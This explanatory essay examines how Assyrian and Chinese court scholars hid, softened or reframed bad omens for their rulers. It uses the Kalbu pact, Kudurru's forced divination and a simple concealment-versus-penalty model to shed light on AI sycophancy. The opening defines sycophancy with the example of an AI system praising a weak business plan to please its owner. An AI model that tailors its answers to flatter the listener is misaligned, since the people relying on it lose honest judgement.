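# How expert advisors to kings handled bad news, and what it suggests for sycophantic AI

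## Who were the royal scholars, and what counted as bad news?

In the seventh century BC, the kings of Assyria, an empire centred on what is now northern Iraq, employed dozens of scholars. They watched the sky, examined the organs of slaughtered sheep, treated illness, performed rituals, and wrote to the king about what they found. Assyrians believed that the gods revealed their intentions through signs in the natural world, so a scholar who read the signs would sooner or later have to tell the king that his life was in danger. The emperors of China employed experts for a similar purpose for about two thousand years. Their state astronomical bureau watched the sky, made the calendar, and reported portents, which were unusual events in the sky or on earth that the court read as Heaven's judgement on the government. In both places, the ruler needed the bad news more than anyone else did, but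 he could also ruin the expert who brought it.

AI developers face a related problem called sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the listener wants or believes at the expense of truth or sound judgement. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a weak business plan because the owner is clearly proud of it, but not if it just words its criticism kindly. The listener is often the system's principal, the person or body that an advisor serves and takes instructions from. An Assyrian court scholar had one principal, the king, while an AI system may have several at once: the user who types the question, the organisation that deploys the system, and the developer that trained it.

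### The court of Esarhaddon and Ashurbanipal

Most of the Assyrian evidence comes from the reigns of Esarhaddon (680–669 BC) and his son Ashurbanipal (668–c. 630 BC). Assyria then held all of what is now Iraq, most of Syria, large parts of Turkey and Iran, and, from 671 BC, Egypt. In *The Assyrian King and His Scholars*, Radner describes the king as the earthly representative of the god Aššur, chosen by the gods and guided by them through signs. He needed specialists to interpret these signs and to keep him on good terms with the gods. Radner writes that the scholars' advice directly influenced his political actions more often than not.

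One surviving tablet lists the experts at court. It gives a day and a month but no year, and Radner dates it to shortly after Esarhaddon's conquest of Egypt in 671 BC. The list opens with 36 men from the five main branches of Mesopotamian learning.

| Profession | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Astrologers (*ṭupšar Enūma Anu Ellil*) | 7 | Read the gods' intentions for the empire in events in the sky and on earth |
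| Exorcists (*āšipu*) | 9 | Protected the king with purification rituals and helped to heal him in body and spirit |
| Diviners (*bārû*) | 5 | Put questions to the gods and read the answers in the organs of sheep |
| Physicians (*asû*) | 9 | Treated the symptoms of illness |
| Lamenters (*kalû*) | 6 | Performed acts of penitence for the king after a bad sign |

Nine experts in foreign traditions follow. Three were "bird watchers", who read omens in the flight of birds, as people did in Syria and Anatolia. Three were Egyptian ritual experts, whom the king may have wanted for their skill in interpreting dreams. The other three were Egyptian scribes.

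The English names for the scholars' professions are approximate. Oracc's *Assyrian scholarly professions*, a page in a large online library of cuneiform texts, explains that the "astrologers" cast no horoscopes, since nobody had yet invented the zodiac, and that "exorcist" is far too narrow a word for the *āšipu*. Astrology was probably a second role for many of these men. If an astrologer reported a threatening sign, exorcists and lamenters dealt with the danger. Diviners, who worked in teams apart from the rest of the court, could confirm or refute the advice and rumours that reached the king. The *ummânu*, the senior scholar whom the king trusted most, ranked above them all.

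None of these places was secure, so a scholar depended for his living on the king he had to warn. The membership of the royal circle changed constantly (Robson 2019, *Ancient Knowledge Networks*). Hopeful scholars petitioned the king to let them in, and men who had lost his favour, the "dead dogs" of the court, begged him to take them back.

### Letters, reports and queries

The scholars left letters, astrological reports and oracle queries. The letters are the most varied, and many answer a question from the king. When a raven dropped an object into a building, Esarhaddon evidently wanted to know what it meant, and the astrologer Balasî sent him a selection of bird omens, according to which he could expect profits. The astrological reports are shorter and follow a set form: a few omens, sometimes a remark on what the scholar had seen, and his name. The queries come from extispicy, in which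 diviners put a yes-or-no question to a god and read the answer in the organs of a slaughtered sheep. They addressed the queries to Šamaš, the sun god and god of judgement. One, translated on the website Things That Talk, begins "I ask you, Shamash, great lord" and concerns giving a royal daughter in marriage. Radner counts some 1,300 letters and reports to the two kings. The standard edition of the queries, available online in Oracc's *Queries to the Sungod* (2020), contains 353.

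All this survives because the scribes wrote on clay. Tablets from Nineveh, the main royal residence, still carry burn marks from the fire that destroyed the palace, which would also have destroyed papyrus or leather. In the spring of 1850 Toma Shishman, the local foreman of the British excavator Austen Henry Layard, found two connecting rooms that held many thousands of tablets. The two men were tunnelling for portable objects and kept few records, so nobody now knows where in the city most of the tablets lay. Robson puts the total from the site at about 31,000 tablets and fragments, including about 5,500 royal letters, legal documents and administrative records.

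The surviving record has large gaps. In a chapter of Procházka, Reinfandt and Tost's *Official Epistolography and the Language(s) of Power* (2015), Radner estimates that the surviving correspondence of the Assyrian kings, from governors and scholars alike, covers no more than thirty years in all. The latest datable queries and scholarly letters come from 650 BC, about two decades before Ashurbanipal's reign ended. The kings wrote very few of the surviving letters, so historians can read much more of what scholars told the king than of what he answered. Conversations at court are lost unless somebody mentioned them on a tablet.

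### How to read an omen

An omen pairs a sign with a consequence, in the form "if X is seen, Y will happen". Assyriologists call the first half the protasis and the second the apodosis. Astrologers took many of their omens from *Enūma Anu Ellil*, a standard series of about seventy tablets named after its opening words. According to Oracc's *Technical terms*, the series covers the moon, the sun, the weather, the planets and the fixed stars. Almost all its predictions concern matters of state, such as the king and his army, enemies, floods, failed crops and disease.

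*SAA 08 370. Jupiter and Scorpius in Lunar Halo*, a short report published by Oracc, shows the form. The scholar Nabû-šuma-iškun first cites an omen that if a halo surrounds the moon and Jupiter stands inside it, "the king will be shut up". He then notes that this halo "was not closed" and concludes that the sign does not portend evil. After a damaged passage about another star, in which only the mention of a good sign is clear, he cites a second omen that if two stars in the sting of Scorpius keep growing brighter, "the weapons of Akkad are raised" (Akkad is an old name for Babylonia). He told the king about the royal omen even though he thought it did not apply and could have left it out. He also gave his reason for setting it aside, which anyone else who had watched the moon that night could have disputed.

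Small differences in a sign changed its meaning a great deal. In Oracc's *SAA 08 328. Fog in Shebat*, a scholar sends the king three omens about fog. Fog in the land means a rich harvest, continual fog means the dynasty will rule the world, and fog that rolls in during the eleventh month means "eclipse of the Kassites", a people who had once ruled Babylonia.

An eclipse of the moon was much more serious. The moon was the god Sin, and an Assyrian account of a campaign in 714 BC calls him "lord of the crown", which may explain why an eclipse was thought to threaten kings. The belief was already old by then. ScienceAlert's *Archaeologists Reveal Ominous Warning in Ancient Babylonian Tablet* describes four tablets, probably from the city of Sippar and about a thousand years older than Esarhaddon, on which Andrew George and Junko Taniguchi found 61 omens, including one that ties an eclipse to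 the death of a king. Which king was threatened depended on the position, timing and duration of the eclipse, and in 714 BC Assyrian scholars decided that an eclipse meant ruin for the enemy.

Even when an omen threatened the king himself, the court could act to avert the harm. Graßhoff (2012), in *Globalization of Ancient Knowledge*, quotes the Assyriologist Hermann Hunger, who explains that a sign was a warning from the gods and "not unavoidable fate". A ritual called a *namburbi* could cancel the evil that an omen predicted. For the worst eclipses, the court temporarily enthroned a substitute king so that the predicted death would fall on him, while the real king underwent a ritual washing.

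### Heaven's warnings in China

In *Connecting Heaven and Man*, Sun (2011) divides the work of Chinese court astronomers into two branches. They used *li*, the mathematics of the calendar, to predict the movements of the sun, moon and planets. *Tianwen*, or "patterns in the sky", dealt mainly with events they could not predict. As the mathematics improved, some events moved from *tianwen* to *li*. Sima Qian, Grand Astrologer around 100 BC, proposed that his colleagues stop treating the backward motion of planets as a sign, because they now knew it was regular. But solar eclipses still counted as signs.

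The reason was the Mandate of Heaven, the belief that Heaven grants the right to rule to the virtuous and can take it away. Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the Former Han dynasty (202 BC–AD 9), taught that Heaven warns a bad ruler in stages. It first sends disasters, then strange events to frighten him if he does not reform. If he still refuses, ruin follows. At a solar eclipse the emperor had to show awe by withdrawing from the main hall, reducing his meals and cancelling court meetings. He might also issue an edict inviting his officials to criticise his government.

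In Assyria an eclipse meant that something might happen to the king, while in China it meant that the emperor had already done something wrong. An Assyrian king had a selfish reason to want the warning, since no ritual could protect him from a danger he hadn't heard about. A Chinese emperor who accepted a portent was accepting blame, and very possibly a change of policy, so other people could use portents to influence him. In the eleventh century, when the chief minister Wang Anshi was pushing through major economic reforms with the emperor's support, his opponents blamed a comet on the reforms and eventually persuaded the emperor to dismiss him. Chinese officials therefore had a motive to exaggerate portents as well as to hide them.

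Babylonian and Chinese sky-watching differed in emphasis. Explorersweb's *Why Ancient Babylonian Kings Feared Lunar Eclipses* quotes George and Taniguchi as saying that Babylonian sky-watching served both to protect the king and to bring his behaviour into line with what the gods wanted. Chinese astrologers had plain danger signs. It was a very bad sign for the emperor if Mars, the planet of fighting, entered the constellation Heart, which stood for the imperial court.

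### What the omens were worth

Eclipses do not kill kings, and the scholars had no special knowledge of the future, but they believed they could point to successes. An astrologer named Akkullanu reminded his king of an omen for a recent eclipse: if Jupiter was present, the king would be safe and a noble dignitary would die in his place. The chief judge died within a month. But a large court has many dignitaries, and at least one will die in most years.

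Historians disagree about how far the omens grew out of experience. Ulla Koch-Westenholz argued that they cannot have been based on empirical fact, because some describe impossible events, such as an eclipse of the moon on the twentieth day of the month, long after full moon. Graßhoff rejects her view and argues that Babylonian scholars searched for regularities in the sky by the same methods they used for weather and disease. His main evidence is a set of Babylonian records called the astronomical diaries, most of which date from several centuries after Esarhaddon. The diaries show that observers took great care, but not that the predictions came true.

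Even though the omens were worthless, the scholars' letters and reports are useful for studying advisors, because the pressures on the scholars were real. A scholar deciding whether to pass on a terrible omen had to weigh the king's anger, his own position and the chance that someone else had seen the same thing. The letters and reports record how scholars reported omens, how colleagues checked their reports, and how some scholars softened or hid what they had found, as a circle of them did under Esarhaddon's father, Sennacherib. The worthlessness of the omens does matter in one way. If the king performed the ritual and lived, nobody could tell whether the omen had been false or the ritual had worked. The court could therefore hardly use results to tell a good scholar from a bad one, whereas an advisor on bridges or budgets can make mistakes that others can see.

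Two other things could still be checked. The first was whether the sign had appeared at all. An exorcist named Bel-le'i seems to have had this in mind when he ended a report by naming a watchman of the gate who had seen it with him (Oracc, *SAA 08 459. Full Moon on 14th Day, Planet Sighted in Taurus*). Archaeology's *Ancient Academia* recounts a quarrel in which Balasî, with the same question in mind, told Esarhaddon that a rival could not tell Mercury from Venus. Modern doubts about the Chinese records are also largely about whether the astronomers saw what they wrote down.

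The second is whether the reading followed the accepted texts. A colleague could look up an omen in *Enūma Anu Ellil* and see whether the scholar had quoted it fairly. This test was not always conclusive, since scholars also drew on omens outside the standard series and on interpretations "from the mouths of scholars", meaning oral tradition. A scholar could report a sign accurately and still mislead the king about what it meant. Anyone awake on a clear night could contradict a false sighting, but only another trained reader could expose a false interpretation. Ashurbanipal, who boasted on his own tablets that he had mastered the scribal art as no king before him had, was unusual in being able to try to check interpretations himself.

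## Why did court scholars hide bad omens from the king?

Most kings could not check an interpretation themselves and relied on their scholars to correct one another. Under Sennacherib (704–681 BC), Esarhaddon's father, the scholars agreed to stop correcting one another. The only account is a letter that Bel-ušezib, a Babylonian astrologer, wrote to Esarhaddon soon after he became king (SAA 10 109 in the standard edition). Its beginning is missing and the rest has many gaps, but the main events are clear.

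### The Kalbu affair

Sennacherib had three chief scholars during his reign. Most Assyrian kings had one, who had often served the previous king too. One of Sennacherib's three was Kalbu. In the Society of Biblical Literature's translation (SBL, 2024), Kalbu "ganged up" with the scribes and diviners without the king's knowledge. They agreed that whenever an unfavourable sign occurred, they would tell the king only that it was an "obscure" sign. Kalbu then censored one report after another.

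"Obscure" was a clever choice. A scholar who called an eclipse obscure did not have to deny what others had seen, and kept back only its meaning. The people who could have supplied the meaning, the "scribes" who read the sky and the diviners who might have checked their advice, had joined the pact. (A king could make such a pact harder by splitting his diviners into panels that were unable to confer.)

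The pact held until something Bel-ušezib calls a demon appeared. In *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, Robson suggests that this was an epidemic, which no omen had led the king to expect. Sennacherib then threatened to punish his scholars if they failed to report an unfavourable sign, but the tablet has a gap where he names the penalty. According to Bel-ušezib, the scribes and diviners took the threat seriously and reported every sign for the rest of his reign. Nobody knows what became of Kalbu, though Robson is certain that Sennacherib replaced him and thinks he may have executed him.

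Bel-ušezib gives no motive for the pact. Robson infers that Kalbu feared angering the king, and notes that Sennacherib's reign was a difficult time for scholars in general. Sennacherib commissioned no work on the temples of Nabu, the scribes' own god. In 689 BC he destroyed Babylon, where much of their learning came from. He also had the Assyrian god Aššur replace Babylon's god Marduk in religious literature.

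### How far can Bel-ušezib be trusted?

The Kalbu story helped Bel-ušezib discredit the court scholars he hoped to join. In the same letter, he complains that the new king, Esarhaddon, has summoned prophets and prophetesses but not him. He says he stood by Esarhaddon when enemies were plotting to kill the future king, and told the queen mother of an omen that her son would rule. Right after the Kalbu story, he writes that signs have appeared "even now" and that the scholars have disregarded them.

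Bel-ušezib himself quoted only part of an omen to show that the heavens had promised Esarhaddon the throne. The omen, from *Enūma Anu Ellil*, is about a king's son who lives in a city on the frontier. In the full version, the prince rebels against his father but fails to take the throne, and a nobody seizes it instead. Bel-ušezib left out the rebellion and the failure. He may only have been shortening a text that every scholar knew, but the missing words would have been awkward for a king who had just marched home from exile in the west after his father's death.

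Bel-ušezib's claim that honest reporting kept Sennacherib alive is also odd. Radner, in *The Trials of Esarhaddon*, describes how two of Sennacherib's sons killed him with swords in a temple at Nineveh in 681 BC. Bel-ušezib was writing soon afterwards to Esarhaddon, the son who succeeded him. If the scholars had reported everything, their reports had not saved the king. But the murder had shocked Esarhaddon, as Elayi (2023) also stresses in *Esarhaddon, King of Assyria*, and he would have been quick to believe that the scholars had once hidden dangers from Sennacherib.

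No other record of the pact survives. Robson suggests that Sennacherib ordered the dishonest reports destroyed, which would explain why archaeologists have found none, but nobody can test this. The affair was recent enough that Esarhaddon could have asked men who had worked under Kalbu, so inventing the whole story would have been dangerous. The pact probably existed in some form, but the details of how it ended come from one man with a grudge. Even if he made up some of the details, he knew the court well and expected the king to find the story believable. The letter does not seem to have harmed him, since Oracc's list of the scholars' letters has thirteen under his name.

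### A diviner among the conspirators

Scholars also had to fear people other than the king. In 671 BC, while the Assyrian army was in Egypt, a woman near the city of Harran, now in southern Turkey, fell into a trance and announced that the kingship belonged to a man called Sasî. She said the god Nusku would destroy Sennacherib's line. Sasî soon had supporters across the empire, including Esarhaddon's chief eunuch, Aššur-naṣir, who was probably commanding the army in Egypt.

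A diviner named Kudurru later wrote to Esarhaddon about his part in the plot (SAA 10 179). The conspirators had taken him to the moon god's temple at Harran and made him ask whether the chief eunuch, Aššur-naṣir, would take the kingship. He told them yes. Radner does not think Aššur-naṣir wanted the throne for himself and reads the question as about Aššur-naṣir's role as kingmaker for Sasî. Kudurru swore to Esarhaddon that the divination had been a fraud and that he had thought only of getting out alive.

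Kudurru's claim that he had lied to the conspirators was also the best excuse he could have given Esarhaddon. If he had honestly read the signs as favouring the rebels, he had told the king's enemies that the gods were with them. Either he had lied to the conspirators or he was lying to the king, and in both cases he was a frightened expert giving a false answer to someone who could have him killed.

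Kudurru said he was writing so that Esarhaddon would not hear of the matter from somebody else and put him to death. He had good reason to worry, because the king's subjects had sworn an oath to report disloyal talk, and Radner notes that the king never received more denunciations than in these months. In 670 BC Esarhaddon executed many of his highest officials.

### Living on the king's favour

A scholar could be ruined without being involved in a plot. Robson points out that several of the Assyrian experts on the court list from Esarhaddon's reign never appear again in the court's plentiful records. Elayi describes Esarhaddon as permanently under the influence of diviners and exorcists, but the king could replace any one of them.

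The best-documented case is Urad-Gula, one of Esarhaddon's leading exorcists. His family dominated the king's circle of scholars, and his father, Adad-šumu-uṣur, was the king's own exorcist. When Urad-Gula fell into disgrace and lost his post, his father had to ask the king to take him back while keeping the king's favour himself. A scholar's mistake could therefore put his relatives at risk too.

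In a long petition to Ashurbanipal, Urad-Gula describes what he had lost. Under the previous king he had earned one or two minas of silver a year (a mina was about half a kilogram), along with an occasional mule or ox and a share of the court's leftovers. Now he owed almost six minas, several years' income, and could not afford sandals or pay his tailor. His two draught animals had died two years before, and he had since walked to the city of Arbela three times and to Assur once. When the king needed an exorcist, he sent for a man from another town, and Urad-Gula took the desert road so that nobody would ask why he was walking.

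He was certainly exaggerating. He calls himself a poor man's son and a man of "stunted ability", but his father was the king's exorcist. He also mentions that he has bought five or six servants, and that when he wrote earlier about his troubles, the king answered the same night, apparently to say he had not known how bad things were. But the letter leaves little doubt that scholars depended heavily on the king for money and standing.

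In his petition, Urad-Gula blames gossip for his fall from favor and insists that he always kept the king's private affairs to himself. Nothing in it suggests that he fell because he had reported an unwelcome omen. But if a scholar could lose his living through court gossip alone, one who had to report that the king might die had even more to worry about.

### When does it pay to hide bad news?

The pressures on Kalbu and Kudurru can be reduced to three quantities. M is the expected cost of telling the bad news, such as the king's anger or the loss of a post. C is the penalty if the advisor hides it and the king finds out, and q is the chance that he does find out. An advisor who cares only about his own safety reports the news when

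M < q × C

and hides it when M is larger. This "reporting inequality" is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the historians. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters.

| Situation | M | q | C | q × C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Hide |
| Discovery more likely | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Report |
| Penalty for hiding harsher | 10 | 0.1 | 120 | 12 | Report |
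| Telling safer | 4 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Report |

At the starting point, the advisor is better off hiding the news as long as the chance of discovery is below M ÷ C, or 20 per cent. A ruler can change the advisor's choice by checking more often, punishing concealment more severely, or making it safer to report bad news.

Kalbu's pact lowered the chance of being caught (q), because the people most likely to expose a false report had agreed to make the same one. Sennacherib responded by raising the penalty (C). He may also have raised q unintentionally, since the scholars now knew he was suspicious. It is therefore hard to say whether the heavier penalty or the fear of being caught changed their behaviour, if it changed as much as Bel-ušezib claims.

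A large pact is also fragile. If ten men share a secret and each has a 3 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. With C at 50, q × C is 13, more than the 10 a scholar loses by telling the king. Kalbu's partners were probably safer, because anyone who talked would have had to admit his own guilt. In Bel-ušezib's account, only a disaster exposed them.

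For Kudurru, M and C were about the same. The conspirators might have killed him if he gave the wrong answer, and Esarhaddon might have killed him if he learned that Kudurru had given the answer they wanted. When the two penalties are equal, an advisor will lie unless discovery is certain. A harsher penalty could not have helped, because there was nothing worse than death. Once Kudurru was away from the conspirators, telling the truth became much less dangerous, and he wrote to the king.

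### Honest mistakes and false alarms

The inequality assumes that the advisor knows the bad news and decides whether to pass it on. Often he does not know it, because a cloud may have hidden the sign, or he may have seen it and not understood it. Sennacherib's threat, as far as it survives, covered any failure to report an unfavourable sign and made no exception for a man who had not noticed it.

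Suppose an astrologer sees a faint ring around the moon and thinks it means nothing. He reckons there is a one in ten chance that something will go wrong later and the king will blame him for his silence. If the penalty is 50, he expects to lose 5 by staying silent and 10 by bothering the king, so he says nothing. If the penalty is 120, he expects to lose 12 by staying silent, so he reports the ring. The same increase in the penalty that produced true warnings in the table produces a false alarm here.

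If the king also punished false alarms, he would raise M for true warnings as well, because a scholar who sees a real danger cannot be sure that others will agree with him. The king would do better to punish only deliberate concealment, but to do that he needs some way to tell a liar from a man who made a mistake.

Alarms had serious consequences in Assyria. Between 671 and 669 BC, Esarhaddon went into hiding three times while a substitute king sat on the throne, and Radner calculates that he did not act as king for a total of nearly a year. Each substitute died at the end of the ritual. The king also needed experts to admit when they did not know something. Esarhaddon suffered from fevers, vomiting and a rash that covered his face, and he kept asking his physician why he could not identify the disease. The physician replied that the symptoms could not be classified. If the king had punished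 that answer, the next physician would have had good reason to name a disease even if he did not recognise one.

### Reluctance without fear

People avoid passing on bad news even when nobody threatens them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in "On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information" (1970). Volunteers were told that another participant should phone home at once, for either good news or bad news, and had to give him the message. When the news was bad, they were more likely to tell him only to call home, without saying what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

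The volunteers had not caused the news, and the man they were speaking to had no power over them. So M is above zero even when the listener is harmless, and a kind king could not have removed it completely. Much like Kalbu's circle, the volunteers said that something had happened but left out that it was bad. An experiment with strangers and a telephone message cannot show how much this ordinary awkwardness mattered at a court where people also feared for their lives.

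### Echoing the boss

An advisor may also slant his report toward what he guesses his superior already thinks. "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, models how this happens. A manager asks a worker to find something out. She cannot observe the truth, so she cannot pay him directly for being right. Instead, she pays him more the closer his report comes to her own rough impression. This is reasonable, because a worker who has investigated properly should usually come closer to it than one who has made something up.

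When the worker has some idea of what his manager thinks, he earns most by reporting his best guess at her opinion. Suppose his own investigation puts a cost at 100, and he gathers that she expects 60. If he considers the two figures equally good guides to the number she has in mind, he reports 80. If he knows her figure exactly, he reports 60, and she learns nothing from him. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess is 100, and the pay scheme does no harm. She can't simply correct for the flattery, because she doesn't know how much he has learned about her views.

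In Prendergast's model, a worker can become a yes-man if his manager has no better standard for judging his work than her own opinion, even if he has no fear of her and no bad news to report. If she makes his pay depend less on agreeing with her, he has less reason to echo her but also less reason to investigate. On a fixed wage, he can be honest without losing pay, but he may have little to report. Assyrian kings were often in the manager's position because they could rarely judge a scholar by results. Developers face the same difficulty when they train AI systems on human approval.

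Another of Bel-ušezib's letters shows how hard it can be to separate a scholar's advice from the king's view. Esarhaddon had written to his troops about invading Mannea, a kingdom in north-western Iran. Bel-ušezib's reply sets out a careful plan in which the cavalry goes in first and the rest of the army holds back until it is clear that the Cimmerians, a neighbouring people, will keep their promise to stay out of the war. Modern translators disagree about whose plan it was. The SBL translation treats nearly all of it as a quotation from the king's orders, so Bel-ušezib would be repeating them back to him with an omen of victory attached. Simo Parpola, who edited the scholars' letters, ends the quotation after the order to enter Mannea and takes the rest as Bel-ušezib's own advice. Bel-ušezib then admits that he does not know the country and tells the king to consult somebody who does.

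## How did Assyrian scholars make bad news acceptable?

Kalbu's circle kept bad omens from the king by calling them obscure. Other scholars reported such omens but presented them carefully, and could often tell the king that the harm would fall on another country or that a ritual would prevent it. Misiewicz (2013) explains in *What the king, my lord, said* that a court scholar who reported an eclipse also had to interpret it and advise the king on how to protect himself. Some of the scholars' techniques changed the content of an omen and others didn't, and a king who had not studied the texts would have struggled to tell which kind a scholar had used.

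### Quoting the omen texts

A scholar could quote omens to warn the king that he might die. Bel-le'i, the exorcist who named a gate watchman as his witness, did this in the same report. The tablet is badly damaged, but in Oracc's edition the surviving predictions include "the king of Babylon will die" and one that a rebel will rise up and kill a king. Bel-le'i was copying out omens, not making his own predictions, so a king who resented them would have had to resent the tradition he relied on for his own safety.

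Quoting an omen let the king see the prediction itself, but the prediction could get lost among others. Bel-le'i's report predicts a happy land and cattle lying undisturbed in the steppe, as well as drought, a whole land deserting the man on its throne, and the destruction of Elam, a kingdom in south-western Iran. One of these omens would probably fit whatever happened next. The scholar also chose which omens to copy and where to stop quoting, as Bel-ušezib did when he left the rebellion out of his omen about the prince.

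### Which king would die?

Eclipse omens rested on the idea that when one of the great lights in the sky went dark, "on Earth a great figure would be eclipsed", as the Assyriologist Andrew George puts it in Archaeology's *Bad Moon Rising*. That figure could be someone other than the king reading the omen. De Ridder's *Five Lands of the Four Corners* (2022) describes how scholars divided the moon's face into four quarters and matched them with regions of the world: Akkad (Babylonia), Amurru (the west), Elam (the south-east) and Subartu (the north, including Assyria). The texts often replaced Subartu with Guti, the land of a mountain people. The month, day and wind could also affect the result.

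One passage of *Enūma Anu Ellil* predicts the destruction of Elam and Guti whenever an eclipse begins on the south side of the moon. Its other predictions for such an eclipse depend on the wind.

| Wind | Further prediction |
|---|---|
| South | The king of Elam will die |
| North | The harm "will not approach Akkad" |
| East | The king of Akkad will die (the tablet is damaged here), with storms and disease |
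| West | The king of Amurru will die |

A scholar who followed this passage changed nothing and applied a rule that his colleagues could look up. Under an east wind, that rule gave bad news for the king of Babylonia. The rules were also too irregular to guess. De Ridder points out that a north wind ought to threaten Akkad, but here it protects Akkad. So a king without the tablets had to take the scholar's word for the result.

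A scholar who wanted to spare the king could have misreported the wind during a lunar eclipse at little risk. People in several cities could see which part of the moon went dark, but the wind might differ from one city to the next, and nobody could check it the following morning. No surviving letter shows a scholar misreporting the wind.

The omen texts also favoured the people who wrote them. In the omens that de Ridder collected from *Enūma Anu Ellil*, the fall of Elam comes up 38 times, against 14 for Akkad and 15 for Amurru. She thinks this was partly wishful thinking about an old enemy. Disaster for Guti was even more convenient to predict, because the Gutians had not mattered politically since the late second millennium BC. A scholar could therefore quote his texts faithfully and still be more likely to predict disaster for foreigners than for his own side.

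In one letter (SAA 10 112), Bel-ušezib went beyond looking up a rule and argued that an invasion had changed a sign's meaning. The sign meant "evil for the land", and "the land" was normally the king's own country. But Assyrian troops had recently invaded Mannea, and Bel-ušezib wrote, "Wherever an enemy attacks a country, the country will carry this evil portent." By this reading, the evil now belonged to the Manneans. He added that Esarhaddon should go back and plunder Mannea completely, because otherwise Assyria would become "the land" again and suffer the misfortune itself.

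Bel-ušezib kept the sign and the word "evil" but changed the victim, which turned a warning to Esarhaddon into a reason to continue his war. If Esarhaddon already wanted to continue it, the new reading was also what he hoped to hear. De Ridder writes that scholars had considerable freedom to reinterpret omens, and could even give one the opposite of its traditional meaning, although the court frowned on open misrepresentation. It is hard to say whether Bel-ušezib's reading was acceptable reinterpretation or open misrepresentation. He told Esarhaddon how he had reached it, so the king or another scholar could object. Nobody could have done that with Kalbu's "obscure" signs.

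Esarhaddon's conquests made this technique harder to use. He ruled Assyria, Babylonia and much of the west, so disasters predicted for three of the four quarters could fall on his own land. Elam and Mannea were still independent, so scholars could honestly assign the predicted disasters to them.

### Setting one sign against another

A scholar could also report a bad sign along with a good one that outweighed it. Jupiter was especially useful during an eclipse because its presence meant, according to an omen Akkullanu quoted to his king, that a noble would die and the king would live. In his report about the moon's halo, in Oracc's edition, Nabû-šuma-iškun sets aside the omen that the king will be shut up, then cites another about the Frond star, which predicts "a sign portending good".

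The king still got the bad news as long as the scholar reported both signs, and he could decide that the bad one worried him more. But the sky has so many stars and planets that a scholar who kept looking would eventually find an encouraging sign. He could look hard for one after a bad eclipse and not bother after a good one. Each report would then be accurate, but together they would make the king feel safer than the omen texts justified.

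The scribes who composed royal inscriptions could reverse an omen's usual meaning without a second sign. De Ridder notes that a bright Mars was usually a bad omen, but in an inscription about Esarhaddon's rise to the throne, Mars shines brightly and by doing so "gives strength to the king and to his land" (translated in Nissinen 2003, *Prophets and Prophecy in the Ancient Near East*). The scribes were celebrating Esarhaddon's success after the fact, and he did not depend on the inscription to learn about danger. A scholar who reversed a bad omen this way in a private report would have left him unprotected.

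### An eclipse behind clouds

One letter shows how a scholar dealt with an eclipse that he could not observe properly. He connects the eclipse with Adar and Nisan, the last and first months of the Babylonian year, and says that the gods had covered the sky over the city where the king was staying. Some words in R. Campbell Thompson's 1900 translation are doubtful, and the Ancient History Sourcebook reprints only part of it, without the opening.

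To tell which country an eclipse threatened, a scholar first needed an observation of it. De Ridder quotes one omen for an eclipse on the fourteenth of Adar. The moon goes dark on its upper, northern side and clears on its lower, eastern side. A west wind and an east wind blow, and the eclipse ends in the last watch of the night. If all this happens, the disaster will fall on Amurru, where the gods are accursed and people desert the cities. A different combination could point to a different country. Under a cloudy sky, the scholar could establish the month and perhaps the day, but not which part of the moon went dark.

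He therefore told the king to write to Assur, Babylon, Nippur, Uruk and Borsippa, and said that the king would hear "for certain" whatever people had seen there. In doing so, he admitted that he lacked the facts and asked for time to get them. He kept the content of his report intact by inventing nothing to fill the gap. He also protected himself, because he would not have to withdraw a confident reading when the other cities replied. Esarhaddon's physician took a similar risk when he admitted that he could not classify the king's symptoms, but he could not send elsewhere for the answer.

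The scholar warned the king before the replies arrived. He sent the king all the omens for eclipses in Adar and Nisan and recommended a namburbi. He then reassured the king by arguing that, since the gods had hidden the eclipse from the king's city, "this eclipse is not directed against the king, my lord, or his country". He ended with "Let the king rejoice!"

The king received the relevant omens, a way to find out what had happened, a ritual to perform and a comforting conclusion. The conclusion is the weakest part, because the kings of Assyria also controlled Babylonia. If people in Babylon had seen the eclipse, they had seen it in the king's own country. The scholar also recommended a ritual against an eclipse that he said did not concern the king, so he may have been less sure than he sounded. If he was wrong, the ritual would still protect the king, and nobody could accuse the scholar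 of doing nothing.

The reassurance did less harm than it would have done alone, because the scholar also sent the omens. The king could judge them for himself and check the sightings. If the scholar had sent only his last two sentences, the king would have learned that there was an eclipse and that he should be happy about it.

### Rituals that undid an omen

The ritual's name, *namburbi*, comes from Sumerian and means roughly "its undoing". The ritual was based on the idea that an omen was a verdict the gods had announced but not yet carried out. An exorcist purified a place, often by a river, and made offerings to the gods. The threatened man then prayed to Šamaš, the divine judge, to change the verdict. The exorcist transferred the evil to something he could get rid of, such as a clay figure, and threw it into the water. The man washed and went home by a different road so that the evil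 could not follow him.

An omen was dangerous only for a fixed term. In a report that Samizdat reposts in Thompson's translation, Irašši-ilu, another scholar who wrote to the king, tells him not to go into the street on an evil day until the omen's time has passed. He adds that the omen of a star lasts a full month. Staying indoors was cheap because it required no exorcist, and Irašši-ilu earned nothing extra by recommending it.

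A remedy gave the king a way to respond to a threat that he could otherwise only wait for. He still heard that the gods had threatened him, and he had to believe it to go through with the ritual.

### The substitute king

If an eclipse threatened the king and his scholars could find neither a foreign ruler to whom the omen might apply instead nor a planet that protected the king, a namburbi ritual was not enough. The court then enthroned a substitute to die in the king's place.

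An eclipse that pointed to one of the king's own lands usually triggered the ritual. The court then chose a man as the king's substitute and gave him royal clothes, a throne and a queen. Nissinen connects a letter about such a throne (SAA 13 37) with the ritual. A prophetess had taken the king's clothes to Akkad, probably the city where the court enthroned substitutes. She announced in a temple, apparently on a goddess's behalf, that the throne should go too. Adad-ahu-iddina, the man responsible for the throne, wrote that he would not hand it over without King Esarhaddon's authorisation.

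The evil also had to pass from the king to his substitute. Oracc lists a letter from the chief scribe Issar-šumu-ereš titled "Transferring Evil Omens to a Substitute", dated to the fourth day of the sixth month of 671 BC. He wrote another fifteen days later about enthroning a substitute. Nissinen explains that purification rituals removed the real king's sins and that the substitute took them on.

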